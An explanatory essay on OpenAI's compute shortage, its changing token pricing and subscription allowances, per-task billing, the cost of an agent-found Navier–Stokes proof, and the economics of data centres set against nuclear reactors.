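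This estimate is crude. The gain in efficiency applies to work of a fixed quality, and customers lose some of it when they move to better models. But the estimate shows that Altman's prediction of a lasting shortage is plausible but uncertain, because a modest change in any of the growth rates would reverse the result.

A shortage also depends on price. OpenAI could have ended its own by charging more, but four days after the July interview it cut the price of its smallest model by 80 percent. The cut could still ease the shortage, because a small model needs less computing power per token, so moving work to it from a larger model frees capacity.

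Altman's long-term answer was to build more capacity. In a summer interview with the podcast Colossus, he discussed the plan to add a gigawatt every week. Friar's interviewers put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so adding one a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, more than 50 times OpenAI's annual revenue in late 2026.

### Paying for results

As complaints about token bills grew, OpenAI's leaders began to argue that tokens were the wrong thing to count. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, predicted in July that businesses would soon stop tracking them closely. *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (Chang, 2026) reports that he expected outside firms to manage the tokens and corporate technology departments to move towards paying for results within 12 months. *AI将转向“按结果付费* (许) gives his examples, which were Ramp, which had introduced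 a tool for tracking spending on tokens, and the legal AI company Harvey, which manages token use for its customers. In both cases someone still has to track the tokens, but the lawyer or salesperson doesn't have to do it.

Friar wrote in an essay for OpenAI at the end of July that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake". The essay includes a good example of why token counts are a poor measure. OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and managed its working history on a set of puzzles, without changing the model itself. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

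A customer who paid by the token would get almost three times as many correct answers and pay OpenAI a sixth as much for output. A company that charges by the token loses income by making such improvements unless they bring in much more work, so competition has to force it to make them. If it charged for each solved puzzle instead, it would keep the savings.

By August OpenAI was letting some large customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer's support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Salesforce and other companies were trying similar arrangements. Customer support suits this kind of billing because companies handle many similar requests and can usually tell whether one has been resolved. It would be harder to agree on when an agent has finished a piece of research or improved a large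 program.

### Smaller allowances and a $500 plan

On 29 September, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously and take responsibility for ongoing work. It introduced a $500 monthly plan the same day, according to *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026). It also halved the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026). People who already had that plan in the last week of September could keep the old allowance until 29 October.

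In *What is ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI gave its "increasingly efficient models" as the reason for the smaller allowance. This is partly justified, since a week before the conference it had released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the allowance counts use at list prices, half the allowance buys as many GPT-6 Sol tokens as the full allowance bought from GPT-5.6 Sol. But a subscriber who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which cost 2.5 times as much per token, would get only a fifth as many tokens.

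So a subscriber who stayed with Sol lost no tokens and may have gained quality, but OpenAI kept the saving from the lower price. Alan (2026), in *除了更贵的订阅和砍半的额度，OpenAI 想做的还是「微信」*, pointed out this combination of cheaper models and a halved allowance. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, thought the new plans were more revealing than dots, because always-on agents would cost OpenAI a lot to run. The two explanations are compatible, since efficiency let OpenAI cut the allowance without taking away work that people were already doing, and the shortage gave it a reason to do so.

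The new plans ration compute by letting subscribers choose how much to reserve. Someone who runs agents every day can pay $500 for the largest allowance, while someone on the $200 plan who liked having plenty to spare now gets less. Subscribers can still predict their bills, but neither plan gives them a reason to use less than their full allowance, because whatever they don't use expires.

In November, developers paid more for a place near the front of the queue. The same tokens could cost five times as much with the surcharge for the fastest service as with the discount for jobs that could wait. That month's cut in the price of cached text mainly helped people running long agent jobs, who had been complaining the most about their bills.

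Two web developers called the mid-November episode of their podcast "OpenAI Nerfed Your Tokens", using gamers' slang for "weakened" (argyleink (2026), in *WWW Ep261 Openai Nerfed Your Tokens*). The list price of the best model fell that month, so they were more likely complaining about the smaller allowances than about the price of a token.

### The plan to charge by the task

On 29 October the podcast Cheeky Pint released a conversation between Altman and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Altman said he strongly disliked billing by the token. OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task instead for its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if some tokens were padding and the work cost more, because they didn't want an opaque price. This account comes from the summary in 虎嗅网's *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (2026),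 an edited Chinese translation of the interview. The podcast's own page, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), titles the last part of the conversation "Token pricing is fake".

These customers' behavior is consistent with that of the telephone users who paid extra to avoid a meter, because a flat monthly rate and a price per task offer different kinds of certainty. The telephone users knew the whole month's bill in advance. A firm that pays by the task knows what one task costs, but its monthly bill still depends on how many tasks it has and how OpenAI values each one. If it pays by the token, it can at least check the count and compare the price with Anthropic's.

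Charging per task is also difficult when some jobs cost much more to run than others. Suppose half of all jobs cost $2 in tokens, the other half cost $40, and OpenAI can't tell them apart beforehand. It has to charge at least $21 per job to break even. Customers who know their jobs are easy will buy tokens from a competitor for $2, leaving OpenAI with the hard jobs and a loss of $19 on each. If it raises the price to $40, customers save nothing compared with buying tokens. Estimating the cost in advance would reduce the problem, but Bai and colleagues found that models were poor at estimating their own token use and that the cost of the same job could vary widely from one attempt to the next.

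But a seller with thousands of jobs can average out this variation far more easily than a customer with five, which is a good reason for the seller to bear the risk, as an insurer does. This probably explains why paying for results had succeeded first in customer support, where jobs are numerous and similar. OpenAI offered it there as an option, while the plan for the next models would have replaced token prices for everyone.

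Spending limits are another way to make metered billing less of a burden. Collison asked Altman how anyone could budget for an agent, since a customer could hardly tell it to do a job and spend no more than $10,000. Altman said that a customer could do exactly that, and the agent would do the best job it could for the money. This may work even though models predict their own use badly, because keeping to a limit is easier than making a forecast. But the customer still wouldn't know whether the job was worth $10,000 or would have been nearly as good for $1,000.

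The writer Dan Davies, quoted in the comments on *AI's Affordability Crisis*, argued that if companies have to tell employees to use tokens sensibly, someone must still allocate them, so predictions of mass redundancy are wrong. He is right that allocating tokens takes human judgement at present. But one manager can set budgets for many agents, so his argument is stronger for a few jobs than for most.

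Altman said that OpenAI did not rank employees by token use, and that being among the heaviest users would count against someone seeking promotion. Staff could still use a lot of compute for something important. He recalled that a few years earlier it was hard to get anything extra by spending more than a dollar on a problem, because a model such as GPT-4 just answered the question. Now a customer could assign a team of agents to one task, or run 10,000 such teams at once.

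Altman himself pointed out that if one company can spend $10,000 on compute and its competitor can spend $100,000, the result is easy to predict. He called how society allocates compute a big question. Cheaper tokens wouldn't settle it, because both companies could buy more and the richer one would still have ten times as many.

### Ten million dollars for one proof

Collison asked about the largest known example of spending on a single problem, a computer-checked proof that OpenAI had published in September. It showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Altman said it had used roughly $10 million of compute, and that OpenAI's mathematical research as a whole had used several hundred million dollars' worth.

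That comes to about $1,000 per agent, or $11 for each hour an agent worked. Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* put the cost much higher, at over $40 million for 130 billion tokens. That is more than $300 per million tokens, six times GPT-6 Astra's list price for output. Altman's $10 million works out to $77 per million, which is still above the list price but easier to believe for an unreleased model. He may have been giving OpenAI's own cost, while Latent Space estimated what a customer would pay.

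Altman bet that within a year of the proof OpenAI would be able to find it again for about $100,000, a hundredth of the original $10 million, because its models would be smarter and it would be better at organising teams of agents. When OpenAI began, it didn't know how many agents to use, whether to choose the most capable model or a slightly weaker one, or how long each agent should work before reporting back. Some of the money therefore paid for learning how to do this kind of work, and later proofs had cost much less on average.

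The bet is bolder than his general expectation in the same interview, that the useful results from a given amount of compute would grow tenfold a year. A hundredfold fall is still believable in this case because first attempts are often wasteful. The cost of one puzzle test had fallen about 390-fold in a year once models no longer needed a thousand attempts. The bet will be hard to test fairly, because the proof is now public and later models may learn it in training. OpenAI would have to use a model that had never seen the proof, or measure the saving on a new problem of similar difficulty.

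Even if Altman wins, few people would call $100,000 too cheap to meter. The saving also might not reduce what OpenAI spends on mathematics, since he said that the amount of compute that could usefully be applied to a single problem was growing exponentially.

### Who pays for the capacity

By the autumn, customers were paying for roughly half of what OpenAI spent. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.60 in 2025, when it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, by Zitron's figures in *AI's Affordability Crisis*. The adjustments may make the two periods hard to compare. The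 loss had still grown, and in three months OpenAI lost more than three quarters of the $14 billion that a January report had predicted for the whole year.

OpenAI's revenue then seems to have stopped growing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". In March the company was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so revenue had still doubled in eight months.

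A two-month pause in growth is too short to show much. OpenAI may have had no more compute to sell, as Altman's slogan that compute is revenue suggests. Or customers alarmed by their bills may have been spending more carefully or moving to cheaper suppliers. New data centres should bring growth back quickly if the problem was a shortage of compute, but they will add costs faster than income if customers were cutting back or leaving.

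Advertising pays for part of the free service. OpenAI planned to show advertisements to users of free ChatGPT and its cheapest subscription, Go, but not to users of more expensive plans (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*). In March, when the advertising trial had barely begun, it was bringing in a little over $100 million a year. By September OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). To cover a loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, advertising would have to earn about $36 a year from every user, including subscribers who see no advertisements.

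Investors cover the rest. The $122 billion that OpenAI raised by the end of March would cover about 11 quarters of losses at the autumn's rate, or eight without the $35 billion that Amazon didn't have to provide immediately. Losses also differ from cash spent, particularly for a company making large commitments to data centres years ahead. OpenAI's suppliers pay for much of that construction and bear the risk that OpenAI can't pay them.

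Like a nuclear power station, a data centre costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to supply with energy. The table compares a gigawatt of each. It uses $50 billion for the data centre, the figure put to Friar, and $15 per watt for the reactor, the cost of Vogtle. The estimate that about 60 percent of investment in data centres goes into hardware that ages quickly comes from *AI's Affordability Crisis*. The table assumes that this hardware lasts five years, the rest of the data centre 20 years and the reactor 40.

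| | AI data centre | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $50 billion | $15 billion |
| Loss of value per year | $7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Share of the cost lost per year | 14% | 2.5% |

Running the data centre at full power for a year would use about $0.7 billion of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Friar accepted an estimate of about $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt, according to Podcast Digest. After $7 billion for depreciation and $0.7 billion for electricity, $2.3 billion would be left for research, staff, free users and the investors' return. An 8 percent return on $50 billion would alone cost $4 billion. On these assumptions, OpenAI has to earn more from each gigawatt or build it for less, which helps explain why it closed Sora and cut the $200 plan's allowance.

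Spare capacity is very expensive because data centres age quickly. A data centre that stands idle for a year loses about a seventh of what it cost, whereas a reactor can be left partly idle for a few years and still have decades in which to sell its power. Unmetered service depends on spare capacity, so AI companies have a strong reason to keep charging by use, even though electricity is a small part of their costs.

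The data centre is a safer investment than a reactor in another respect. A reactor makes only electricity, which can be sold only where power lines reach. A data centre's chips can train a model one month and run it the next, and their owner can move them from videos to programming, as OpenAI did, or rent them to a competitor. This protects a company that backed the wrong product, but not if the whole industry has overestimated how much AI people will buy.

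How long chips keep earning money also depends on the shortage. While demand exceeds supply, even old and inefficient chips stay in use. If the hardware lasted eight years instead of five, it would lose under $4 billion of value per gigawatt each year instead of $6 billion, and the return would look respectable. If supply overtook demand, owners would switch off the least efficient chips first, perhaps well before five years, so the investors funding abundant computing would do best if it arrived slowly.

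*AI's Affordability Crisis* also quotes a calculation by the Financial Times and the investment bank Panmure Liberum, which compared the largest builders' expected AI revenue from 2025 to 2030 with their expected investment. Only Amazon had a positive return, at 7.2 percent. Microsoft's was minus 9.2 percent, and that of Oracle, whose complex in Michigan includes a one-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI, was minus 35.6 percent. Stopping in 2030 understates the return on equipment bought in 2029, which would still have most of its working life left, though a reactor's owner would have another 35 years to make up a shortfall. The calculation also overstates returns because it leaves out all running costs, including electricity and wages.
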